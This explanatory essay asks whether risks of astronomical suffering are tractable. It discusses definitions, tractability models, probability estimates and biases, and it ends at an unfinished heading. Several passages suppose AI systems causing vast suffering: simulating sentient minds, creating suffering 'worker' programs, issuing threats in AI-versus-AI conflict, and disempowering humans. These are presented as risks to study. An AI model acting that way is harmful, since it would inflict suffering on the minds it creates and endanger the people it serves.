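# Are suffering risks too speculative to work on?

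## What s-risks are and why they are called intractable

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an outcome with vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and it grew out of the older term "existential risk". In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat either to end intelligent life from Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that this definition lumps together futures with nobody in them and futures full of misery, and they wanted a separate name for the second kind.

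S-risks and existential risks overlap only partly. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe in which nobody suffers. Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk, in which a future holds 10^35 happy beings and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. With one sufferer for every ten billion happy beings, civilisation still achieves nearly all of its potential, but the event counts as an s-risk because the number of sufferers is enormous.

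Hardly anyone disputes that such outcomes would be terrible. The usual objection is that they are too speculative to work on, so nobody, not even specialists, could predictably reduce them.

### Two definitions

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a conference talk, Max Daniel defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond everything Earth has seen. Althaus and Gloor had earlier used the future as the comparison, requiring that the suffering be significant "relative to expected future suffering", where "expected" means that each possible amount is weighted by its probability. They also excluded suffering that nobody could influence. Writers have not distinguished the two definitions very carefully. Daniel's text also contains the future-based definition, which it opens with before arguing from the historical one, and Baumann's *S-risk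 FAQ* (2017) gives both.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference to how likely s-risks are. Take all the suffering in Earth's history as one unit, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the ordinary course of space settlement would bring 1,000 units, spread thinly over a huge and mostly contented population. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that adds a million units. Expected future suffering is then 11,000 units (1,000 plus 1% of a million). If the benchmark is Earth's history, an s-risk is certain, because ordinary settlement alone would bring a thousand times as much suffering. If it is expected future suffering, only the catastrophe is large enough to count, so the probability of an s-risk is 1%.

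80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, accepts in its profile of the field, *‘S-risks’*, that the future could hold vastly more suffering than the past, simply because many more individuals may live in it. But people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours guesses that the probability of those is very low, much lower than that of extinction. So if one person calls s-risks likely and another calls them very unlikely, they may agree about the future and just be using the term differently.

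Both definitions have drawbacks. Comparing total suffering with Earth's history is a little crude, because the total can rise while the typical life gets better. Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a book review, also criticizes defining s-risks by an unprecedented total. The comparison with expected suffering identifies the part of the problem that is large and can be changed, which is what someone choosing a project wants to know. But two people with different forecasts will disagree about which events are s-risks, while the threshold based on history does not depend on forecasts.

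### Three types and a precedent

The standard classification of s-risks is by cause. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides them into agential (intentional), incidental and natural.

An intentional s-risk could arise from a war between two powers with the technology to create and torment huge numbers of minds. One might threaten to do so unless the other yielded, then carry out the threat when the other refused. Sadism or hatred could also lead a power to create such suffering, but the threat scenario requires neither. Daniel stresses that agents competing for the same resources can end up causing suffering that they all dislike.

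In the incidental type, suffering is a by-product. An advanced AI system might run millions of simulations of human minds to predict how people will behave in a conflict, and the simulated minds might be detailed enough to feel pain. This scenario is possible only if artificial minds can suffer. Several leading theories of consciousness allow that in principle, as Baumann points out, though philosophers have not settled the matter.

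Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes. If wild animals on many planets suffer from hunger, disease and predators as they do on Earth, the total suffering could be astronomical. Baumann worries least about this type, because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and he knows of no reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If people took wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

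He offers all these scenarios as informed guesses. He thinks that together they might make up only a small fraction of the danger, with the rest coming from possibilities nobody has imagined, much as no medieval scholar could have imagined the atomic bomb. This admission from a researcher in the field is some of the critics' best evidence.

Writers on s-risks cite factory farming most often as a precedent. Farmers worldwide have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni. Hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer. People wanted cheap meat, confinement was the cheapest way to produce it, and most of those who could have paid for something better did not. Baumann's incidental scenarios have the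 same structure, but with digital minds instead of farmed animals.

Factory farming is good evidence that new technology combined with indifference can cause large-scale suffering that no one intended. It is not itself an s-risk that has come true, because for Baumann an s-risk must exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. It is much weaker evidence about whether suffering will reach that scale, since it doesn't show whether astronomical numbers of sentient beings will ever exist, or whether those who control them will be as indifferent as meat buyers have been.

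### Worst in scale, but worth working on?

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three criteria. Importance, or scale, is how much harm the problem does. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would be expected to solve. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing, and it matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest opportunities. Todd illustrates neglectedness with poverty in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and all countries combined spend under $200 billion a year on development aid. The United States spends $1.7 trillion a year on domestic welfare, and about 40 million people there live in relative poverty.

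A problem can score as high as one likes on importance and still be a bad choice. Daniel made the point against his own side, with an argument that he set up in order to reject:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. Therefore the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

He accepted the second premise because his definition of s-risks made it true. He ranked risks by scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them), and s-risks rank highest on both. The first premise is false because scope and severity leave out how probable the outcome is, whether anyone can prevent it, and who is already trying. If s-risks had a probability of zero, or if no action could reduce them, working on them would make no sense, however bad they were.

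One kind of s-risk really is intractable. The expansion of the universe puts some regions permanently out of reach, so nobody can reduce any suffering there, though it may be immense. Baumann calls such suffering lamentable but says it does not merit any effort.

Daniel did not conclude that s-risks in general are like that. He thought they were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, and that reducing them was "at least minimally tractable" because some existing AI safety research already helps. He left open whether they should be anyone's first priority. Most of the disagreement is about whether "minimally tractable" work is worth choosing over the alternatives. That question is harder to ignore because the field's first researchers chose the subject for how bad the outcomes would be, before anyone had found a promising way to prevent them.

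### Who works on s-risks

80,000 Hours puts the number of people working explicitly on s-risks at fewer than 50 worldwide. In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, it puts the number working to reduce risks from AI at under 10,000 and describes even that problem as hugely neglected.

The figure of 50 comes from the September 2022 profile, and no newer worldwide count seems to exist. Two organisations that work mainly on s-risks allow a partial check. The Center for Reducing Suffering publishes Baumann's work and studies the ethics of suffering and practical ways to reduce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, studies conflict between AI systems and malicious behaviour in language models. In November 2026 its *Team* page listed nine staff, four research affiliates and eight summer fellows. With 21 people at one of the two main groups, some of them temporary, a worldwide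 total below 50 is still plausible, though a few dozen independent researchers could push it over.

The count also leaves out people who reduce s-risks while aiming at something else. Daniel included some AI safety and AI policy researchers among them, and DiGiovanni makes a similar point about people who work against political polarisation. These people make the problem less neglected than it looks from the headcount. A tiny field may still have good opportunities that nobody has taken, or it may be tiny because capable people looked and found little to do.

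80,000 Hours rates s-risks "sometimes recommended", a step below its top priorities. It says that work on them could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact openings there. The organisation is unusually tolerant of uncertainty, and says it is open to problems where it is unclear what to do, or even whether work has much effect. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", which it calls "currently more speculative" but potentially critical as AI develops. They were still listed there in November 2026.

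### Four claims inside "too speculative"

"Speculative" normally means a claim rests on little direct evidence. Critics who call work on s-risks speculative may have any of four complaints in mind.

The *probability* claim is that s-risks are too unlikely to deserve attention. Althaus and Gloor were answering this claim when they imagined a critic who would discount their scenarios as extremely speculative or ignore them altogether.

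The *prediction* claim is that the events are too far off, with too many technical and political changes in between, for anyone to foresee how they would come about. Baumann's medieval scholars are in this position.

The *direction* claim is that nobody can tell whether a given action helps or harms. Efforts to make AI systems follow human intentions might prevent an uncontrolled system from causing vast suffering, but they might also give a cruel ruler a more obedient AI, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. S-risk researchers take this complaint seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences.

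Finally, the *feedback* claim is that researchers get no results showing whether their work is succeeding. Baumann concedes much of this too. He writes that when a scenario has no comparable precedent, there are no clear feedback loops, and the usual evidence-based approach does not straightforwardly apply.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. Suppose a town lies below a mountain lake held back by an old wall.

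Suppose the wall has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any year, but engineers know which gate would give way, know that a new one would help, and can test it every spring. Of the objections to working on s-risks, only low probability would apply to this wall.

Now suppose the wall will almost certainly fail at some point in the next thousand years, but no one can know when or why. The only difficulty here is prediction, because moving houses to higher ground protects people whatever the cause, and the council can count the houses it has moved.

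In a pure case of the direction claim, the wall is likely to fail next spring, at a crack that everyone can see. The only remedy is to drain the lake quickly. That reduces the load on the wall, but it may also make the waterlogged banks collapse, and engineers can't tell beforehand which effect will be larger. Gauges would show which is larger within days of opening the sluice.

Last, suppose surveyors can tell that a glacier will drop into the lake in about eighty years, and that the wave will probably break the wall. Steel anchors are sure to strengthen the wall, but nobody will learn whether they strengthen it enough until the wave arrives. The builders therefore have to choose between designs without seeing one succeed or fail.

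Keeping the claims apart matters because a good answer to one may not address another, and may even strengthen it. Althaus and Gloor reply to the charge of speculation that many separate routes lead to astronomical suffering, so some route may be fairly likely even if each one is improbable. That is a reasonable reply to the probability claim, provided the individual routes are not vanishingly unlikely. But it strengthens the prediction claim if much of the danger lies in routes that nobody has thought of, because having many such routes makes it harder to know what to prevent.

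The claims also differ in how much they would weaken the case for working on s-risks if true. A low probability reduces the value of prevention proportionally, but a large enough harm can make up for it. Not knowing whether an action would reduce the harm or add to it is a more serious problem, because if both are equally likely, the size of the harm gives no reason to prefer acting to doing nothing. Researchers can do good work without feedback, but if they started in the wrong direction, they could continue for decades without finding out.

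## Estimating tractability when a problem's difficulty is unknown

Effective altruists often treat their three criteria for comparing problems as factors to multiply together. Each has its own units:

- Importance is the benefit per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the number of percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

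The intermediate units cancel, and the product is benefit per extra dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving each 1% of a problem would prevent 1,000 years of severe suffering, and that 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of it. If the world spends $10 million on the problem, a 1% increase costs $100,000 and prevents 100 years of suffering, or one year for every $1,000.

Researchers can usually find out roughly how much is currently spent on a problem. Tractability is harder to estimate, because they have to guess how much work an unsolved problem still needs. A charity that hands out bed nets knows roughly what the next thousand nets will cost, while someone looking for a way to prevent an s-risk may not know the cost of success to within a factor of a thousand.

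### A model for unsolved problems

Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) offers one way to make the guess. It is part of a series for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Cotton-Barratt called the models in the series quite crude but easy to work with, and meant them as a starting point for rough estimates.

In the model, every problem has a difficulty D, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D solves none of the problem, and nobody knows D in advance.

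Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D has no reason to think it is more likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years than between 1,000 and 10,000. So all tenfold ranges get equal probability, as do all doublings. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. It needs a lower limit x and an upper limit y, because no distribution can spread probability evenly over infinitely many doublings. Cotton-Barratt calls it the box model because it is a rectangle when drawn on a logarithmic scale.

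The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is the share of the box that lies to the left of z:

P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000, the box spans four tenfold ranges. The first 1,000 researcher-years of work cover two of them, so the chance of success by then is one half.

Now suppose people have spent z and failed. That rules out everything to the left of z and leaves a box of width ln(y/z). The next doubling, from z to 2z, covers ln 2 of that width, so:

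P(success by 2z, given failure up to z) = ln 2 / ln(y/z)

This holds as long as 2z is no larger than y. The lower limit x has dropped out because it no longer matters how easy the problem might have been.

Suppose, again with invented inputs, that researchers have spent 300 researcher-years on a problem (50 people working for six years) and think it could take at most 100,000. The chance of success in the next 300 researcher-years is then ln 2 / ln(100,000/300), which is about 0.69/5.8, or 12%. If the upper bound is a hundred times higher, at 10 million, the chance falls to about 7%, which is still more than half of the original estimate.

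Both figures assume that some amount of work would solve the problem. If there is only a 10% chance that it is solvable at all, the figures fall to 1.2% and 0.7%. Evidence that a problem can't be solved is therefore a much stronger reason to think it intractable than evidence that it is very hard.

Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, each doubling has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however many have already failed. The number α sets how quickly very high difficulties become improbable, and a value of 0.18 again gives about 12%. In the box model, the chance rises slowly as doublings fail (in the example, it is 13.5% after 600 researcher-years), because researchers are getting closer to the maximum possible difficulty. That is a strange reason for optimism if the maximum was a guess. But the box model is more practical, because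 most people find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value of α.

The model leads back to the three factors. If B is the benefit of a solution, Cotton-Barratt finds that an extra dollar is worth kB/z. B is the scale of the problem, and 1/z is its neglectedness. The remaining term, k, is tractability:

k = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y, and θ is a correction for how badly the box describes the problem. The upper limit is inside a logarithm, so it seldom changes the answer by more than about a factor of ten. But a tiny p or θ can make k tiny. Cotton-Barratt's example of a tiny p is a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible. The example of a tiny θ is sending people to other stars, which may be possible but certainly won't happen soon.

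He applied a closely related formula to nuclear fusion, using rough estimates of $5 billion in spending a year, $1 trillion in benefits a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is so far. With these estimates, each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit.

Timing affects B differently for fusion and s-risks. A working reactor would be useful every year after it was built, so extra research mostly brings the benefits forward, whereas a way to prevent a catastrophe is useless if it arrives too late. Cotton-Barratt mentions a similar exception, a cipher that someone needs to break only once, to read a single message. For problems like these, we need to estimate the chance that extra work produces a solution in time, and the doubling formula gives that chance only if the doubling can happen before the deadline.

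### How much can tractability vary?

Thomas Kwa used the same reasoning in 2022 to make a more general claim. He imagined two people who agree that one cause is 300 times larger in scale than another, but one of them suggests that it might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thought the claim about tractability was much stronger than it sounds.

Kwa took as his baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance. Kwa thought that most problems that are solvable in theory would be at least that tractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and people rarely find such problems that are also large and neglected. Most problems worth considering should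 therefore lie within a 100-fold range of tractability.

The box model supports the lower end of that range. For a doubling to have only a 1% chance of success, the remaining box has to be 100 doublings wide. That puts the upper limit at about 10^30 times what people have already spent, which nobody believes about an ordinary hard problem. A critic who thinks the tractability of s-risks is far below Kwa's range needs a reason other than difficulty.

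Kwa's argument depends on logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same expected progress. For a single problem, this assumption mainly expresses ignorance about its difficulty. Cotton-Barratt argues separately that in a field with many problems, each doubling of effort should solve a roughly equally valuable batch if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. He tested this on 100 imaginary problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. The return on extra effort after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the return after 200, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns.

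The range depends on where people draw a problem's boundaries. One reader of Kwa's argument suspected that people define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but still look possible to make progress on, which would make their tractabilities look more alike than they are. Redrawing the boundary doesn't distort the full product, because importance per percentage point changes in the opposite direction. But the effect of boundaries on tractability is a good reason not to compare tractability scores on their own.

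Kwa allowed three exceptions. The first covers problems where returns are far from logarithmic. Clearing a heap of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per tonne throughout. A reply to Kwa gave a more awkward case, the covid-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on it when the disease appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because distributing it to billions of people was bound to cost far more.

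The second exception is a problem that is unsolvable in principle, as teleportation may be. The third is one that nobody has a plan for attacking. This idea comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who pointed out that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He thought a problem with large consequences was important only if scientists had a reasonable way to attack it.

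### The Riemann hypothesis

One of Kwa's examples of a very hard problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He thought a thousand times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of settling it.

In May 2026, the problem looked like a clear case of Hamming's exception. *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly any mathematicians were working on it. James Maynard of Oxford told Howlett that he had no good idea of how to start, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers didn't expect anything to happen. In August, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (Howlett, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had tried to solve it and failed, but had made significant progress on a related problem.

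On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to stand until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before.

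Researchers may later find a way to approach a problem that has none now, and the people who know a problem best can be badly wrong about how much work is left. This weakens any argument that s-risks are intractable because today's researchers don't know where to begin.

The case is weaker evidence for Kwa's 100-fold range, because it is a single case and is famous because it ended in success. It also doesn't test his thousandfold figure, because AI changed both how many hours of work were available and what each hour could achieve. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that Maynard thought it too early to say how far the proof rests on new concepts and how far on existing techniques. If it rests mostly on existing techniques, the problem was always easier than its reputation suggested.

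Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence required for this success doesn't generalise far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Parts of s-risk research, such as the theory of bargaining, are also abstract, but getting rival governments to act on the results is not.

### Which exceptions fit s-risks?

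Only some s-risks are unsolvable in principle, such as suffering in regions that nobody can ever reach. No known law of physics makes it impossible for a civilisation to prevent its own conflicts and technologies from causing astronomical suffering. But prevention might require rival powers to show restraint for a very long time, and a critic could consider that unlikely on political grounds. In the model, this means a low p, which reduces estimated tractability as much as an equally low p based on physics.

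Research into many separate questions fits the pattern of logarithmic returns reasonably well, but putting the results into practice may not. If a safeguard works only when every leading AI developer adopts it, persuading half of them may provide very little protection. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning of a field, and the s-risk field is at that stage, with fewer than 50 people working explicitly on it. It isn't obvious whether the approximation would overestimate or underestimate early returns, because the first researchers may make easy discoveries or may spend years on groundwork before they can make any.

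Whether anyone has a plan of attack depends on the scenario. If Daniel was right that some existing AI safety research already helps, people have at least a partial plan for some s-risks. But nobody can aim research directly at scenarios that no one has imagined, and Baumann suspects that these may make up most of the danger.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scenarios researchers can name account for a fifth of the danger, and that research on them does nothing to reduce the rest. A 12% chance of solving the named scenarios then works out to an expected 2.4% of the whole problem solved per doubling, which is low but still within Kwa's range. If there is also only a 10% chance that even the named scenarios are preventable, the figure drops to 0.24%, which is about a fortieth of Kwa's baseline and outside his range.

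Not knowing how much work s-risks need is therefore a poor reason to call them intractable. Doubt about whether they can be prevented at all is a much better reason, but the box model doesn't help assess that doubt, because we have to estimate p by other means.

### What neglect and failure reveal

Readers raised two objections to Kwa's argument that matter a good deal for s-risks. One is that extreme neglect may be a sign of difficulty. One reader looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send money. Given enough time, donors could pay people to set up such organisations, but the reader doubted that the returns would be logarithmic.

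S-risk research has got past that stage, since at least two organisations employ people to work on it. The broader worry remains that capable people looked at the subject and left. But people also have reasons to neglect s-risks that are unrelated to difficulty. For example, the possible victims don't exist yet, and nobody can sell them protection. Neglect should lower p somewhat, but how much depends on how many people seriously tried, which we can't learn by counting those who stayed.

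The other objection is that failed effort is evidence of intractability. The objector and a defender of the narrow range discussed a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. The defender thought the next 100 hours probably had more than a 1% chance of success, since the pupil might find a trick. The objector thought less than 1% was reasonable for a pupil who had used up every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. The defender agreed that the chance depends on whether the pupil can learn new material, but thought a whole research field is less likely to get stuck in that way.

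In the example with 300 researcher-years, an upper limit of 100,000 and a 10% chance that the problem is solvable, failure in the next doubling lowers the chance of solvability only from 10% to about 9%. If researchers carry on without success until they have spent 30,000 researcher-years, it falls to about 2%. The chance that the following doubling succeeds is then 1.3%, almost the same as at the start, because if the problem is solvable, the work required must be close to the upper limit. But that doubling takes 30,000 researcher-years, while the first took 300. A long run of failure therefore makes further work much less worthwhile, mainly because each doubling takes so much more work. S-risk research is young enough that its lack of a solution so far is only weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable.

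*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a person who knows neither which approaches to a problem are valid nor how quickly a valid one will work. When an attempt fails, they can't tell whether the approach was poor or the problem is hard. Ten failures by different methods are therefore more worrying than ten failures by the same method. S-risk research is a small field, so many approaches may never have been seriously tried.

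### A recognisable solution and harmless effort

All the updating above requires that people can tell when they have succeeded, which Cotton-Barratt states as a condition. Someone who would not have recognised a solution cannot conclude from not having seen one that D is larger than z.

With the Riemann hypothesis, the condition held about as well as it could. Experts had agreed on an exact statement beforehand. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate programs checked the proof. S-risks have no such statement to check a proposed solution against. A safeguard against threats between AI systems might look sound for decades and then fail in the first real conflict. Researchers might also have already found something that works and not know it. In either case,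 researchers can't cross out the left side of the box, and the 12% becomes the chance of reaching a solution that they might not recognise or use.

The box model also assumes that effort never does harm, so the expected return on a dollar is never below zero. If some work on s-risks makes them worse, a 12% chance of success is not enough to show that the next doubling is worth having, even if it costs nothing.

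## How much weight to give a low and uncertain probability

Even a cheap and reliable way to prevent an s-risk would be worth little if the s-risk would almost certainly not happen anyway. Researchers have mostly described the probability of s-risks in words rather than numbers, and their descriptions conflict.

### Verbal estimates

80,000 Hours considers outcomes worse than extinction far less likely than extinction, while Daniel, in his Center on Long-Term Risk talk, said s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor went slightly further in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, calling the two kinds of risk comparably likely. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala said some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might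 be even more likely than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. But DiGiovanni, also writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, since space settlement alone could meet the definition based on Earth's history. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, judged that settling space was more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guided the settlers. Someone can agree with him and still think a future worse than extinction is very unlikely.

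Definitions don't explain the whole gap. Daniel introduced s-risks as outcomes even worse than extinction, the same outcomes 80,000 Hours considers very unlikely. Some of the remaining disagreement may be moral. Daniel describes a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. People who think the happiness outweighs the suffering will prefer this universe to an empty one, and people who give priority to suffering may not. The two groups could agree on every forecast and still give very different probabilities for "worse than extinction".

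The rest of the disagreement is about facts. Daniel argues that s-risks require only artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, both of which people already expect for unrelated reasons. He also thinks cruelty accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. Or an AI might create "worker" programs that learn from suffering, as people learn from pain not to touch a hot plate.

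On the other side, DiGiovanni notes that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. 80,000 Hours adds that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will cause astronomical suffering on purpose, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could be a by-product, because the agents making the decisions may not be the ones who suffer.

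### Surveys and forecasts

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked experts for the probability of an s-risk. In the online discussion *How likely are s-risks*, someone asked for published figures. The person who replied gave no number and said the field had no consensus.

Forecasts of extinction give some idea of what Daniel's comparison implies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused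 by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions.

If s-risks are "not much less likely" than AI extinction, these figures suggest, very roughly, a probability between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent. The question put to AI researchers covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and some futures in which humans lose control could themselves be s-risks. The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly reworded version of the researchers' question. No group has a track record of predicting events this far ahead.

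The closest thing to an expert estimate covers only part of the question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents put the chance that digital minds will ever exist at 73%. Assuming the first one arrives by 2040, their median estimates suggested that digital minds' total capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of that arrival. They disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good.

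Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The survey also covers only scales far below astronomical. Even a billion digital minds leading miserable lives would suffer far less in total than all the beings in Earth's history, given the scale of factory farming alone.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, because belief requires little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. If the reward is infinite, any probability above zero seems enough to justify belief. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* explains a modern variant called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $100 and promises to return an infinite sum the next day. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but anyone who decides only by multiplying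 values by probabilities seems obliged to pay.

A finite promise also works if it is large enough. Critics worry that s-risk researchers are making the same argument, with an astronomical number of victims in place of the money.

Daniel replied that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books. Pascal's argument does not show that one kind of hell is more probable than others, including a hell for people who believe in the wrong god. Daniel said that worries about s-risks draw on the best scientific theories and on general knowledge of the world, including the history of wars and factory farming.

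This is a good answer to the charge that s-risks are arbitrary stories. We have no more reason to expect the mugger to reward payment than to punish it, so the two possibilities cancel out. We do have evidence that competition and indifference cause suffering. But a probability estimate based on evidence can still be tiny. If careful reasoning led to a probability of one in a trillion, people would still have to decide whether the harm is large enough to outweigh how unlikely it is. Daniel claimed only that this kind of reasoning "could in principle" show that the probability is not negligible.

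The Center for Reducing Suffering tries to close this gap by arguing, as Althaus and Gloor did, that the probabilities of many separate routes add up. Twenty independent routes with a probability of 0.1% each would give a total of about 2%, but at one in a billion each, the total would be only one in 50 million. The routes are also not fully independent. Many of them require space settlement or digital minds, so if those never arrive, many routes are ruled out at once.

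A figure as low as one in a billion is nevertheless hard to justify. Suffering on an astronomical scale has a probability of 0.7% if we combine the 73% chance that digital minds will exist with a 10% chance that their suffering outweighs their happiness and, if it does, a 10% chance that it grows to that scale. The two 10% figures are invented. If both were 1%, the result would be about one in 14,000, and to reach one in a billion, both would have to be about one in 27,000. A critic would need to be more than 99.99% confident that each of these two unprecedented developments won't happen, and that level of confidence needs evidence just as a high probability does.

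### Shrinking a noisy estimate

An estimate of how much good the work would do can still be unreliable when the probability is plausible, because it also depends on guesses about the number of victims and the effect of research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take such estimates literally. Very few projects achieve thousands of times more than others, while rough calculations are often wrong by factors of thousands. So when a rough calculation gives an enormous result, a mistake is usually the more likely explanation.

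Donors can allow for this by combining the estimate with a prior, which is what they believed before they saw it. If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and the estimate's errors are also normally distributed, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread. Suppose an average project has a value of 0 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. If a calculation values s-risk research at 1,000, with an error whose standard deviation is 1,000, the adjusted estimate is 1,000 × 1 / (1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001. For a modest project with an estimate of 2 and an error of 1, the adjusted estimate is 1, which is about a thousand times higher.

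If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, bigger claims end up worth less. An estimate of a million with an error of a million shrinks to about a millionth. Someone with this prior can refuse Pascal's mugger without a special rule about tiny probabilities.

But this result depends mostly on the assumption of a normal distribution, which gives a project less than a one in 10^23 chance of being worth 10 or more. Nobody knows enough about projects to be that sure. Suppose instead that one project in a thousand comes from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 1,000. This is a simple fat-tailed prior, one that gives extreme values a realistic chance. The same estimate of 1,000 now shrinks to about 0.45, roughly 450 times the earlier result. Nearly all of that 0.45 comes from the small chance that the project belongs to the wider group, in which case its expected value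 is 500.

If only one project in a million belongs to the wider group, the answer falls back to about 0.0015. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a strong reason to distrust a single rough calculation, but we can't use it to work out how much s-risk research is worth unless we know how common extraordinary opportunities are. Applying the formula to an estimate that already allows for their rarity would also shrink it too much, because the same evidence would be counted twice.

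### Looking for the worst scenarios

Choosing the highest of many estimates creates a further bias. Suppose researchers assess 100 equally important scenarios, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-ranked scenario will look about 2.5 units more important than it is, even if every assessment was unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. The problem is worst for scenarios with the least evidence, because their estimates tend to have the largest errors and so are the most likely to reach the top.

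Gloor admits that s-risk research is vulnerable to this mistake, because its founders started with the worst outcomes and then looked for the most likely and most severe routes to them. He says this can lead to a winner's curse, which is the same bias, named after auctions in which the person who most overestimates an item tends to win it. He also mentions confirmation bias, because people who look for reasons why something might happen usually find some.

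The curse affects some parts of the case more than others. Daniel pointed out that people expect artificial sentience and superintelligent AI for unrelated reasons, so those forecasts did not come from a search for terrible outcomes. The steps from these technologies to astronomical suffering are more suspect, because people looking for s-risks worked out many of them. The case for conflict as a cause is less suspect than the case for some of the stranger scenarios, because scholars of war studied why rational opponents fight long before anyone wrote about s-risks.

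### Should anyone ignore tiny probabilities?

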